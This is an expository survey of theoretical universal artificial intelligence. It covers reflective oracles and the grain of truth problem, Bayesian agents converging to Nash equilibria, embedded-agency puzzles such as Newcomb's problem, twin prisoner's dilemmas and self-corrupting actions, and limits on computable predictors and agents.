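*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced a new kind of oracle that solves this problem. Programs with a random tape can query the oracle about one another. Each query is about whether a program *T* outputs 1 with probability greater than a fraction *p*. In later versions, *T* also reads a history *x*. *T* can query the same oracle as it runs, so the oracle also answers questions about the effects of its own answers.

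Write λ(1 | *x*) for the probability that *T* outputs 1 after reading *x*. If *T* almost surely outputs 0 or 1, the oracle is reflective when

$$\lambda(1\mid x)>p\ \Rightarrow\ \text{the answer is }1,\qquad \lambda(1\mid x)<p\ \Rightarrow\ \text{the answer is }0.$$

If λ(1 | *x*) equals *p* exactly, the oracle may answer at random, with any probabilities, and it makes a new draw each time a program queries it.

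This freedom blocks the diagonal argument. Take a program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong. If the oracle instead answers 1 with probability *r*, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *r*. If 1 − *r* were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, which makes 1 − *r* equal to 0. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 0 every time, which makes 1 − *r* equal to 1. The only consistent value is *r* = 1/2, because the program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random.

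Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to show that one oracle can handle all programs at once. The probabilities assigned to the answers to each question determine how all the programs behave, and this behaviour determines which answers are correct. A reflective oracle is an assignment that is correct for the behaviour it causes. In the example just given, the correct answer jumps from 1 to 0 as *r* passes 1/2, and a graph with a jump can miss the diagonal line on which the assigned and correct answers agree. Allowing every probability from 0 to 1 at the jump fills the gap, so the graph has to cross the line. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem guarantees that some assignment is correct for all questions at once.

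Some programs may never output anything. For these, the oracle picks a number *q* that is at least the probability of output 1 and at most 1 minus the probability of output 0, and answers as if *q* were the probability of output 1. This divides the probability of no output between outputs 0 and 1, so every program yields a proper measure.

The oracle can choose *q* freely, so its answers don't reveal in general whether a program halts. Suppose *T* runs a program and outputs 1 if that program halts. If the program halts, the oracle must answer that *T* outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. If the program runs forever, the oracle may give the same answer. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein prove that no single method of using the oracle's answers solves the halting problem for every reflective oracle.

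### Matching pennies between two programs

An agent that chooses between actions 0 and 1 can use the oracle to find the better one without simulating its opponent. Let *V*(0) and *V*(1) be the expected rewards of the two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fallenstein and colleagues define a program *E* that samples what would happen under each action and outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\big(V(1)-V(0)+1\big).$$

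This exceeds 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether *E* outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and takes the answer as its action. If the two actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random. Either answer is then fine, so the ties that raised AIXI's level of uncomputability are harmless here.

Suppose two such agents play one round of matching pennies, where action 1 means heads. The first shows heads with probability *s*₁ and the second with probability *s*₂. For the first agent, heads is worth *s*₂ and tails 1 − *s*₂, so its program *E* outputs 1 with probability *s*₂. For the second agent, heads is worth 1 − *s*₁ and tails *s*₁, so its *E* outputs 1 with probability 1 − *s*₁.

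If *s*₂ were above 1/2, the first agent would always show heads. Then 1 − *s*₁ would be 0, and the second agent would always show tails, which contradicts *s*₂ being above 1/2. If *s*₂ were below 1/2, the first agent would always show tails and the second always heads, another contradiction. So *s*₂ is 1/2, and *s*₁ must also be 1/2, since any other value would make *s*₂ either 0 or 1.

Both agents therefore play the game's only Nash equilibrium. The randomness in their play comes from the oracle's answers, not from an instruction in either agent. Each agent decides by making a single query to the oracle, which avoids the endless regress of two programs simulating each other.

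Fallenstein and colleagues prove the general result for games in which any number of players each choose once. When all players decide in this way, the oracle answers their questions reflectively if and only if their play is a Nash equilibrium. For every Nash equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs, some reflective oracle makes the players follow it.

### A class that contains its own best responses

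In a second 2015 paper, Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Taylor extended the idea to AIXI and to long series of decisions. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein then used it to solve a version of the grain of truth problem. Their hypotheses are all the environments that programs can produce with a random tape and one fixed reflective oracle, after the oracle has distributed any missing probability.

This class contains every computable environment whose percepts never stop. For any environment in the class, some program with the oracle follows an optimal policy, provided that the agent discounts future rewards in a computable way. The program can compute the value of each action to any precision by looking far enough ahead, and it uses the oracle to break ties. The Bayesian mixture over the class is itself in the class, so an agent that plans with the mixture can be part of an environment in the class,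 which is not true of AIXI and its class. Leike writes in his thesis that a Bayesian agent therefore has a grain of truth even if its environment contains other Bayesian agents "of equal power".

With weights such as 2 to the power −K, the plain weighted average of the laws in the class loses some probability. Its forecasts also raise the same difficulty as the ordinary mixture's, so it is unclear whether a program with the oracle could sample from them. Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a program that refers to its own text. To forecast the next symbol, the program approximates from below the weighted average's probability for the longer string, then divides by the probability that it itself gives to the string so far, including any probability the oracle has distributed. It finds this divisor by binary search, asking the oracle whether each next-symbol probability is above 1/2, then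 above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Twenty questions determine each one to within a millionth. This is not circular, because the questions concern only the shorter string. The resulting law belongs to the class and dominates every law in it.

Putnam's construction does not rule this out, even though a program with the oracle can find which bit the mixture gives the higher probability and print the other. The program's output distribution is in the class, so the mixture must learn to predict it. Whenever the mixture's forecast differs from 1/2, the program prints the less likely bit with certainty, and the forecast is off by at least 1/2. If describing the program takes 20 bits, the bound on total squared error allows at most about 28 such steps on average. At all other steps the forecast is exactly 1/2, where the oracle may answer at random, so the program no longer prints a definite sequence.

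Closure also improves prediction in worlds without other agents. Kusum proves that the reflective mixture learns rules that give the probabilities of only some bits, even if the remaining bits follow no computable law. The proof compares the mixture with a hypothesis that uses the rule where it applies and copies the mixture's forecasts elsewhere. That hypothesis is in the reflective class because the mixture is. For a rule 20 bits long, the expected sum of squared errors on the bits it covers is at most about 7 plus a constant. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether the ordinary mixture can do the same.

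### How the class avoids the impossibility results

Wyeth and colleagues explain that Nachbar's third condition fails for the reflective class, and the other three can hold together. The class contains a policy that at step *t* determines which action the *t*th program in a list of all programs is more likely to take, and does the opposite. Any deterministic policy in the class appears somewhere in the list, say at position *k*. At step *k*, that deterministic policy takes an action to which the first policy gives probability 0.

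They answer Foster and Young by pointing out that the class is countable, so it cannot include payoffs perturbed by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also set the missing probabilities so that the two sides in matching pennies have exactly equal values. This answer is valid, but a countable set of payoffs has probability zero under any continuous distribution, so almost every perturbed game falls outside the class. Foster and Young's conclusion still holds for players whose payoffs could be any real numbers.

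### Convergence in known and unknown games

Two kinds of convergence theorem follow. In the first, the players know the game and repeat it forever, as in Kalai and Lehrer's setting. If every player uses the dominating mixture as its belief about each opponent and always chooses a best response, then for every ε, with probability 1, play is close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game from some time on. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein claimed this result in 2016, but Wyeth and colleagues (who include Leike and Taylor) write that the 2016 paper did not state or prove it fully correctly, and they supply a proof.

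In matching pennies with a discount factor close to 0, this means that both players end up showing heads about half the time, unpredictably. Random play emerges even though a Bayesian player always has a deterministic policy among its best options. The deterministic best responses may lie outside the class, which does contain best responses that let the oracle break ties. The theorem doesn't limit how long convergence takes.

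The second kind of theorem covers players who don't know the game and may not know that other players exist. Bayesian players can then fail to reach an equilibrium, as Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein show with dogmatic priors. Suppose the first player in matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while the second always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds but could win them all, and the second wins one third but could also do better. If each believes firmly enough that any departure from its habit leads to a reward of 0 forever, neither will try anything else. Both players' beliefs give positive weight to the true environment, so having a grain of truth does not guarantee an equilibrium.

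Thompson sampling solves this as it did for a single agent. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein prove that if all players in any computable game use it over the reflective class, then for every ε, the probability that a given player's policy is within ε of a best response tends to 1. The game doesn't have to repeat, and it can be cooperative, competitive or a mixture of both. The prior weights must add up to 1 here, because otherwise a player might sample no environment at all. This rules out the usual weights of 2^(−K).

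This result is weaker than it may sound. As with a single agent, a player who has fallen into a trap while exploring can satisfy the theorem with no prospect of reward. Players also don't generally learn how others would react to moves that nobody makes, so their policies may be poor for situations that never come up. Players who knew the game and one another's policies from the start could play optimally in every situation.

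### In what sense the solution is computable

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein give a search procedure that converges to a reflective oracle, which the fixed-point proof doesn't provide. At stage *k*, the procedure considers tables that answer the first *k* questions in a fixed list, using only probabilities that are multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. To test a table, it runs the programs in those questions for *k* steps and checks that no answer contradicts the outputs so far. If a table passes, the procedure tries to extend it to one more question and a finer grid of probabilities. If no extension passes, it backtracks.

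Ten questions already allow about 10³⁰ possible tables. But the number is finite at every stage, so the search can return to each stage only finitely often, and its answers converge to a reflective oracle. This oracle is therefore limit-computable, and so are the policies in the theorems above.

By this measure the reflective agent is easier to approximate than AIXI, although it can handle more worlds. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats this as a strong point in the reflective agent's favour, since AIXI may be as high as level 3 when it must choose exactly the best action. But the reflective agent is still an ideal with unlimited computing power.

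### One oracle for everyone

All these theorems require the players to use the same oracle. Suppose two drivers each choose a side of the road, and both receive 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. Both choosing left is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing right. The result of Fallenstein and colleagues implies that one reflective oracle makes both drivers choose left and another makes both choose right. If each driver consults a different one, they choose different sides and receive 0, even though each reasoned correctly from the answers it received.

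If the drivers meet repeatedly, each can learn a simple habit such as "always right", because it is computable and so belongs to every reflective class. Neither is guaranteed to learn behaviour that depends on the other's oracle in more complicated ways. If no program with the first driver's oracle can reproduce what the second driver does, the first driver's beliefs contain no grain of truth, as with two AIXIs.

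Different reflective oracles can make very different classes of measures computable. Wyeth and colleagues show that for any probability measure, even an uncomputable one, there is a reflective oracle with which a program can compute it. Each oracle still gives only a countable class. Every class contains the computable measures, and whether any other measure belongs to every class is an open question.

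Classical game theory assumes that the players somehow expect the same equilibrium. The shared oracle plays a similar role, since it fixes in advance how the players' beliefs about one another fit together. This assumption is weaker than it looks in one respect, because players who share an oracle still have to learn one another's policies and may start from different priors. But the theory doesn't explain how separate agents would come to have the same oracle. They could all run the same search procedure, with its questions in the same order, although that would also require prior agreement.

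Wyeth and colleagues concede that this critical assumption is hard to justify. They suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind, and it is natural for a single agent that predicts itself.

Meulemans and colleagues propose a different oracle, which answers questions about the forecasts of one particular universal mixture. The hypotheses in that mixture may consult the same oracle. This oracle does not assign missing probability arbitrarily, which brings it closer to Solomonoff's original theory. But every agent that uses it must have the same prior, so the agents have to agree on more than they would with a reflective oracle. Each agent may also ask only a limited number of questions per action, so it can plan optimally only a fixed number of steps ahead, whereas agents with a reflective oracle can plan for an endless future.

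## Worlds that contain the agent itself or predict its choices

A second AIXI falls outside the first one's hypothesis class because no program can compute what it does. The form of AIXI's hypotheses also excludes some worlds, and would do so even if AIXI were computable. Each hypothesis is an environment that receives actions and returns percepts. It can react to an action in any way that a program can specify, but the action always comes from outside. Even if an environment contained a copy of a computable agent's program, the copy's output would not determine the action that the environment receives, and nothing in the environment could alter the program that sends the actions.

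Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this separation with two characters. Alexei plays a video game in which he sees only the screen, touches only the controller, and never has to think about himself. Emmy is a robot inside the world she is trying to change. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, so the world can damage her, contain copies of her or predict her. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei and AIXI dualistic.

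When a world includes the agent, its law gives probabilities for whole histories of actions and percepts. This law determines what follows the actions the agent takes, but may not determine what would have followed other actions. If it doesn't, several environments in AIXI's class can give the right percepts but have different optimal actions.

### An action that damages the agent

Suppose AIXI controls a robot with two levers. The first gives a reward of 0.5 at every pull and the second gives nothing. The robot can also draw a surge of current, which gives a reward of 1 once but corrupts its memory, so that its program pulls the second lever forever. Future rewards count 1 per cent less with each step.

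Even an AIXI that knows the reward for every action will choose the surge. Its formula takes a maximum at every later step, so AIXI assumes that it will keep pulling the better lever. It values the surge at 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, and a life without surges at 0.5. The surge is actually worth 0.01. AIXI correctly predicts the percepts that follow each action, and its only error is about its own later actions, which none of its hypotheses cover. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that an environment containing the agent may modify the agent's algorithm, and that the agent may then fail to take the actions it planned.

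AIXI's class contains an environment in which both levers stop giving reward after a surge. This environment gives the same percepts as the real world, because the damaged program never pulls the better lever again. AIXI would avoid the surge if it gave this environment a weight of more than about 1 per cent. But pulling the levers before the surge can't shift weight towards it, and the damaged program does not use the percepts it receives afterwards.

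The robot might learn about the danger by watching surges ruin other machines. Even then, a hypothesis that simulates the robot's electronics needs a point at which AIXI's actions enter the simulation. They could enter at the processor or at the wires to the motors. While the processor works, both versions give the same percepts. If the actions enter at the motors, AIXI expects to keep control of its arms after something destroys the processor. (If the damage ends the percepts altogether, the missing probability of a semimeasure can represent it.)

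For the same reason, AIXI has no motive to back up or repair its own program, unless doing so improves the percepts that would follow a given series of actions.

### A predictor that fills boxes

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

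The agent sees what is in the opaque box only after choosing. A very simple environment can therefore give the same percepts as a perfect predictor by filling the box after the agent acts, according to the action it took. This environment satisfies the chronological condition because the percept that reveals the contents comes after the action.

Let *c* be AIXI's weight on this waiting environment, and suppose that in all its other hypotheses the contents do not depend on the action. Taking only the opaque box gains $999,000 in the waiting environment and loses $1,000 in the others, so on average it gains

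$$999{,}000\,c-1{,}000\,(1-c)=1{,}000{,}000\,c-1{,}000$$

dollars. AIXI takes one box if *c* is above one in a thousand. That is a low threshold, but a waiting environment whose program is ten bits longer than that of a single rival already falls just short of it. If the game repeats, AIXI needs to try each choice only once to rule out the hypotheses that the box is always full or always empty. It may then become rich while being wrong about when the money goes into the box.

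A predictor that infers the agent's choice from its past actions already fits into the class. Suppose it fills the box whenever the agent took only one box in the previous round. This environment is computable, and once AIXI has learned it, AIXI gives up $1,000 in each round to get $1 million in the next. In the last round it takes both boxes. The predictor may use any computable method of inference. It may even run an approximation of AIXI for a fixed number of steps, though it will then sometimes be wrong.

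In another version, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. The contents are now part of a percept that comes before the choice, so an environment would have to calculate AIXI's choice from the history, which no program can do in general. If AIXI follows a simple rule, such as always taking both boxes, a simple program still gives the right percepts. Otherwise AIXI may have no exact hypothesis, in which case only the guarantee about total loss remains.

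In a single encounter with no later consequences, AIXI would take both boxes if it saw the million, because the money is already there in every hypothesis that fits what it sees. A predictor that foresees this leaves the box empty, so AIXI gets $1,000.

### Actions as evidence

Everitt and colleagues argue that a dualistic theory cannot properly express Newcomb's problem, because the theory needs a probability for each percept given each action and the problem does not determine which probability to use. They add a hidden state, here the contents of the box. The agent's action does not affect this state but may be evidence about it. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of the hidden state given the action, while causal decision theory uses its probability without conditioning on the action.

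In their version, the box is full with probability 1/2 and the predictor errs with probability ε. For an evidential agent, taking one box is worth 1,000,000(1 − ε) dollars and taking both is worth 1,000 + 1,000,000ε dollars. Taking one is better whenever ε is below 0.4995, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than chance. For a causal agent, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000, whatever ε is. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that they cite, which had 931 responses, 31.4 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 21.3 per cent favoured taking one.

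The toxoplasmosis problem favours the causal agent. A parasite makes people fond of cats and also causes unpleasant symptoms. Someone offers the agent a kitten, which it would enjoy petting. Petting the kitten is evidence of having the parasite but doesn't cause infection. The evidential agent refuses, so it misses the pleasure without improving its health.

Everitt and colleagues extend causal and evidential decision theory to series of actions. An evidential agent can treat either its next action or its whole future policy as evidence, so evidential decision theory has two versions. They programmed both versions and the causal theory, and ran all three on five problems. In one variant of Newcomb's problem, the agent can first pay $300,000 for a contract that will cost it another $2,000 if it takes both boxes. In another, it can look into the opaque box before choosing. In the longer toxoplasmosis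 problem, it can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it before any kitten appears.

| Problem | Evidence from the next action | Evidence from the whole policy | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | one box | one box | both boxes |
| Newcomb with a contract before the prediction | no contract, one box | no contract, one box | contract, one box |
| Newcomb with a chance to look | does not look, one box | does not look, one box | indifferent to looking, both boxes |
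| Toxoplasmosis | does not pet | does not pet | pets |
| Toxoplasmosis with a doctor | sees the doctor, does not pet | no doctor, does not pet | sees the doctor, pets |

The policy-based agent skips the doctor because it already counts its future refusal to pet a kitten as evidence that it is healthy. Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by how much utility an agent obtains by following it, and conclude that neither evidential nor causal decision theory is the final answer.

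AIXI resembles the causal agent in that its actions never change the weights of its hypotheses. But it can also give weight to a waiting environment, in which the action itself determines what is in the box.

### A twin that runs the same program

Two copies of one agent play the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs that Meulemans and colleagues use. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Two copies of the same AIXI that break ties in the same way and have seen matching percepts always make the same move.

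An environment that copies the agent's latest action gives the same percepts as this twin, and it is one of the simplest in the class. There, cooperating yields 1 more than defecting. If the other player's move does not depend on the agent's, defecting yields 1 more than cooperating, whatever that move is. In a single round, AIXI therefore cooperates only if it gives the copying environment a weight above 1/2.

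If the game repeats and both have defected so far, the copying environment fits the history, but so does an opponent that always defects. Suppose these are the only two hypotheses and the discount factor is 0.9. Cooperating once as a test loses 1 point if the opponent always defects, and leads to a total gain of 10 points if it copies. AIXI runs the test if the weight on copying is above 1/11. Below that, both twins defect forever and each gets half of what mutual cooperation would have given them.

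The copying environment fails when the twins receive different percepts. The twin's move is then AIXI's response to a history that the first AIXI never had, and in general no program can produce it. The first AIXI also learns little about its twin from its own past moves, because Bayes' rule changes its weights only when percepts arrive. A thousand moves that fit a policy π do not by themselves support the hypothesis that the twin also follows π. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their causal graphs do not capture the connection between copies either. When an agent plays against its own source code, the two moves are linked logically rather than causally.

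### The five-dollar bill

An obvious remedy is to use hypotheses that also predict the agent's actions. But to compare two actions, the agent needs to know what would follow each of them, and if it is certain that it will not take action *a*, the probability of any percept given *a* is 0/0, which is undefined.

Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent that reasons by logical proof can do even worse. The agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it knows its own program and its world's program. It looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*". It takes the five if it finds such a proof with *x* greater than *y*, and otherwise takes the ten.

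Let P be the statement that if the agent takes the five, it gets $5, and if it takes the ten, it gets $0. If P had a proof, the agent would find it and take the five. P would then be true, because a conditional whose first part is false counts as true in logic. With enough time, the agent can prove that P is true if P has a proof. By Löb's theorem, P then has a proof, so the agent finds one and takes the five. More thinking does not help, because the proof is correct.

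AIXI avoids the problem because its hypotheses take actions as inputs, so each one specifies what follows any action. Theories whose hypotheses also predict the agent's actions need another safeguard. Everitt and colleagues require the agent's model to give every action a positive probability. Meulemans and colleagues require the same of the mixture and call this a grain of uncertainty. The mixture meets this condition if it includes one universe in which everything happens at random.

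### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to put AIXI's actions into its hypotheses is to treat actions and percepts as one long sequence and predict it with Solomonoff's mixture. Wyeth and Hutter analyse the resulting agent, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Let λ be a hypothesis about the whole sequence and ρ the mixture of all such hypotheses. When joint AIXI considers an action *a* after history *h*, it uses the weights

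$$w(\lambda\mid ha)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)}.$$

Joint AIXI shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted the action, then forecasts the percept with the new weights. This makes it an evidential agent that treats only its next action as evidence.

Joint AIXI chooses its actions by maximising reward instead of following a program in its class, so the usual convergence theorem does not apply. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. In their test world, the reward again equals the agent's action, which is 0 or 1. They show that for some uncomputable sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the correct percept does not tend to 1. This follows directly from the raw mixture's failure on repeated bits.

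The product of joint AIXI's probabilities for the correct percepts tends to 0 along this series, so its total loss grows without bound. By contrast, if the copying environment has a 20-bit program, AIXI loses at most 20 bits on it in total, whatever the actions.

Normalising the joint mixture solves much of this problem. If a deterministic environment in the class keeps returning percepts, the probability that the normalised mixture assigns to the correct percept tends to 1, even if an adversary picks the actions. It is an open problem whether anything similar holds in environments that involve chance, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

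It is also unknown whether joint AIXI would ever choose a harmful series of actions by itself. Only uncomputable series can do the harm, but joint AIXI's own actions may be uncomputable. Nobody has proved or disproved that joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

Wyeth and Hutter mention another mixture that might combine the advantages of both agents. It turns every joint hypothesis into an environment, then updates the weights on percepts alone. This mixture dominates AIXI's, so it cannot fail in the copying world.

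### Beliefs about whole universes

Meulemans and colleagues also let the agent predict its own actions, but they choose the hypothesis class so that it contains the truth. Each hypothesis is a universe, meaning a law for the agent and its surroundings together. The agent updates the weights of these hypotheses using both its actions and its percepts, as joint AIXI does.

Keeping the true universe in the class raises the same circular problem as a world with two AIXIs, even if the agent is alone. The universe includes the agent's policy, which depends on its prior, so changing the prior also changes the universe that the prior has to cover.

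The solution is again an oracle that the programs can consult, either a reflective oracle or the alternative that Meulemans and colleagues designed. With either oracle, a program can do the agent's planning, pass each action to the environment's program and pass the percept back. The combined program consults only the same oracle, so the universe it produces belongs to the class. With the second oracle, the agent can still plan further ahead and reduce its errors as time passes. With both, the agent's forecasts of its own actions and percepts converge to the true probabilities.

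Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent that always plans a fixed number of steps ahead, and relies on predictions of its own actions after that, can fail to reach the best policy under its own beliefs. This can happen in a computable environment, even when the agent's hypothesis class contains the true universe.

Their example of the twin prisoner's dilemma shows how beliefs about similarity lead to cooperation. Two agents with the same prior play repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round, so reputation plays no role. Neither knows at first that the other is a copy. Each gives this a starting probability α. With probability 1 − α, the other player's policy is an independent draw from the same distribution over policies. Let *m*ₖ be the probability that such a draw defects in the first *k* rounds if its opponent does too. After *k* rounds of mutual defection, the probability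 that the other is a copy is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}.$$

An agent cooperates once the probability of a copy exceeds 1/2. Suppose α is 0.1, the policy that always defects has a weight of 0.05, and each defection halves the total weight of the other policies that still fit. After four rounds, *m*ₖ is about 0.109 and the probability of a copy is 50.4 per cent, so both agents cooperate from the fifth round on. If α were 0.04, the probability could never rise above 45.5 per cent, and they would defect forever.

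An AIXI that gave the copying environment a starting weight of α, and spread the rest over the same independent opponents, would make exactly the same moves as the embedded agent. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that one can always construct a dualistic agent that behaves like theirs. But AIXI has to believe that its action controls the other player's, whereas the embedded agent only has to believe that the same program may be running twice. The embedded agent can then use what it knows about itself to predict the other player when the two see different things.

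Meulemans and colleagues argue that α should be large under a prior that favours short programs, since a universe with two copies of an agent takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. But this compares the copies with only one pair of different agents. There are far more such pairs, and their combined weight could still be greater. Their theorem shows only that, whichever universal machine defines the prior, some universes have an agent and environment that are more probable together than they would be if independent, and that the factor can be arbitrarily large.

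They also prove that, in repeated games, such agents converge to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best one under its own beliefs and those beliefs come arbitrarily close to the true probabilities of what happens. Permanent cooperation between twins and permanent defection are both such equilibria. If the agents' beliefs about themselves and others are independent, the result is an approximate Nash equilibrium, as for ordinary Bayesian players.

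Cooperation depends on evidential reasoning, since a causal agent with the same beliefs would defect in every round. Meulemans and colleagues chose evidential decision theory partly because it makes new forms of cooperation possible. They also chose it because current AI models that predict both actions and observations work with conditional probabilities, but neither reason resolves the toxoplasmosis problem.

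### How far to give up the separation

Orseau and Ring (2012) go further in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, which defines a measure of intelligence for an agent computed by its environment. The environment can also modify the agent and limits it in time and space. Orseau and Ring first let the agent and the environment share storage, then let the environment carry out all of the agent's computation. The surge that corrupts the robot's memory would pose no special problem here, because the corrupted memory would be part of the environment's next state.

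In the most extreme version, the agent is just a set of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter concede that this version seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful account of intelligence.

One argument for keeping agent and world separate is that it simplifies the theory. AIXI can assign an expected reward to every action without predicting itself, and its forecasts converge if the true environment is in its class, even though its own policy is not in any class. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that the difficulty of proving anything about joint AIXI justifies Hutter's building a separate mixture for environments. Demski and Garrabrant, who use AIXI mainly as a contrast, say they feel they really understand how agents like Alexei work and want to understand Emmy in the same way.

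The separation is also accurate in some settings. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a program that plays chess, Go or a video game, where the environment receives only the agent's moves. In their view, an agent that must check, repair or upgrade itself needs a model that includes itself. They wrote in 2015 that this level of autonomy was mostly limited to distant space probes and robots in deadly surroundings, but that it might become crucial for generally intelligent agents that keep improving themselves.

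## Agents that can be built and the computable worlds they miss

Any agent that someone could build runs a program, so its policy is computable. For every computable policy, there is a computable world in which the policy fails. AIXI avoids this problem only because its policy is not computable.

### A world built against the agent

Lattimore and Hutter prove this with a version of Putnam's diagonal argument, applied to actions. For any computable policy π, they define an environment that gives a reward of 1 if the agent's action differs from the one π would choose after the same history, and 0 otherwise. This environment is computable because a program can run π at each step and compare the two actions. An agent that follows π receives 0 forever, while an agent that always does something else receives 1 at every step. The gap between the best value and π's value is always 1, whatever the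 discount function, so π is not even weakly asymptotically optimal.

Such a world can be simple. Suppose an agent has two levers, starts with the left one, repeats its last choice after a reward of 1 and switches after a reward of 0. The world built against this agent gives a reward of 1 for the right lever at odd-numbered steps and the left lever at even-numbered steps, and otherwise 0, whatever the agent has done before. The agent starts on the left, gets 0 and switches, and the same thing happens at every later step, so it never receives a reward of 1. An agent that alternated starting on the right would receive 1 at every step.

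Lattimore and Hutter note that their proof does not rule out a weakly optimal policy that uses a random tape. A small change to the construction rules out such a policy if a program can compute the probability of each action from the history. With two actions, the world can compute these probabilities to within 0.01 and give a reward of 1 only for the action with the lower estimate. The agent then receives at most 0.51 per step on average, when it could have received 1. With ten actions, it would get little more than a tenth of the available reward. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, uses the same step to show that a predictor cannot avoid failure by guessing randomly.

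### How long a general predictor must be

Legg also works out how the length of a predictor's program limits what it can learn. A predictor guesses the next bit of a computable sequence, and it learns the sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes. A very short predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 learns any sequence of a million random bits followed only by zeros.

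Every predictor fails on some sequence that is hardly more complex than the predictor, because a program can run the predictor and output the opposite of each prediction. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to *n* must therefore have complexity at least *n* minus a constant.

A predictor only slightly longer than this is enough. For *n* = 1,000, it needs to contain the number of programs of up to 1,000 bits that print endless sequences, which takes about 1,021 bits to encode. Before each guess, it runs all programs of up to 1,000 bits until that many have printed enough symbols, then picks one whose output matches the data and guesses its next symbol. Eventually, only the endless programs have printed enough symbols, and the guesses become correct. One could recover the halting box's answers from a count in the same way.

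The sequences that only a long predictor can learn are extremely slow to compute. Legg proves that one fixed, short predictor learns every sequence whose *n*th symbol, from some point on, takes fewer than 2ⁿ operations to produce. Any other computable time limit would also do. The need for long predictors is therefore less discouraging for physical worlds, which may well be much faster to compute. But the short predictor tries all programs of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ operations each. Its hundredth guess could take about 6 × 10⁶⁰ operations.

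Mathematics is also of limited help in finding long predictors. Legg shows that for any consistent formal system, once *n* passes some threshold, probably around 1,000, no proof in the system can establish that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*. If such a proof existed, a program could search for it and print the predictor. This program would be only about log₂ *n* bits long, plus a constant, but the predictor it printed would have a complexity of about *n* or more, which is impossible for large *n*. Legg concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. The same limits apply to agents, since they have to predict the rewards that follow their actions.

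### A model that has to fit inside the agent

Ordinary worlds can be too large for an agent inside them to model exactly, so the problem remains even if a world designed to defeat one particular agent seems too contrived to matter. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that an exact model of the physical world would need an astronomical number of states, and that computing the world's behaviour takes far more work than an agent inside it can do.

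An agent with *N* bits of memory can be in at most 2ᴺ states. If anything outside the agent can vary independently of it, even a single switch, the world has at least 2ᴺ⁺¹ states, so the agent can't have a different state for each one.

The agent may still know the laws of its world. The rule of the Game of Life fits in a sentence, however large the grid, and a program can contain its own text. But the agent lacks the memory to store the world's current state and the time to run the laws forward. Suppose a second computer of the same speed runs a copy of the agent's program and rewards the opposite of whatever action the copy chooses. It needs only one more comparison per step than the agent's own calculation. But the agent has to evaluate all its hypotheses within that calculation, so in general none of them can do what the second computer does.

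The world can therefore be stochastically computable, as AIXI assumes, even when all of a real agent's hypotheses are false. How much this matters depends on whether any of those hypotheses is close to the truth.

### What two restricted agents can learn

AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, considers only policies whose programs have at most *l* bits and take at most *t* operations per step. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will collect. AIXItl admits a program only if a formal proof of bounded length shows that its estimate never exceeds its expected reward under the universal mixture. At each step, AIXItl runs all the admitted programs and takes the action with the highest estimate. Measured by these estimates, it does at least as well as any program it admits.

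AIXItl takes about *t* × 2ˡ operations per step. With *l* = 100, a computer that performed 10¹⁸ operations per second would need about 40,000 years to choose one action, even if each program took a single operation. The search for proofs happens only once, at the start, but its running time grows exponentially with the permitted proof length. AIXItl may also leave out a policy that acts well if a proof of its estimate would be too long.

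AIXItl's program is short, since its length grows only with the logarithms of the limits. The world that Lattimore and Hutter's construction builds against AIXItl therefore also has a short program, but it runs slowly because it has to do everything that AIXItl does.

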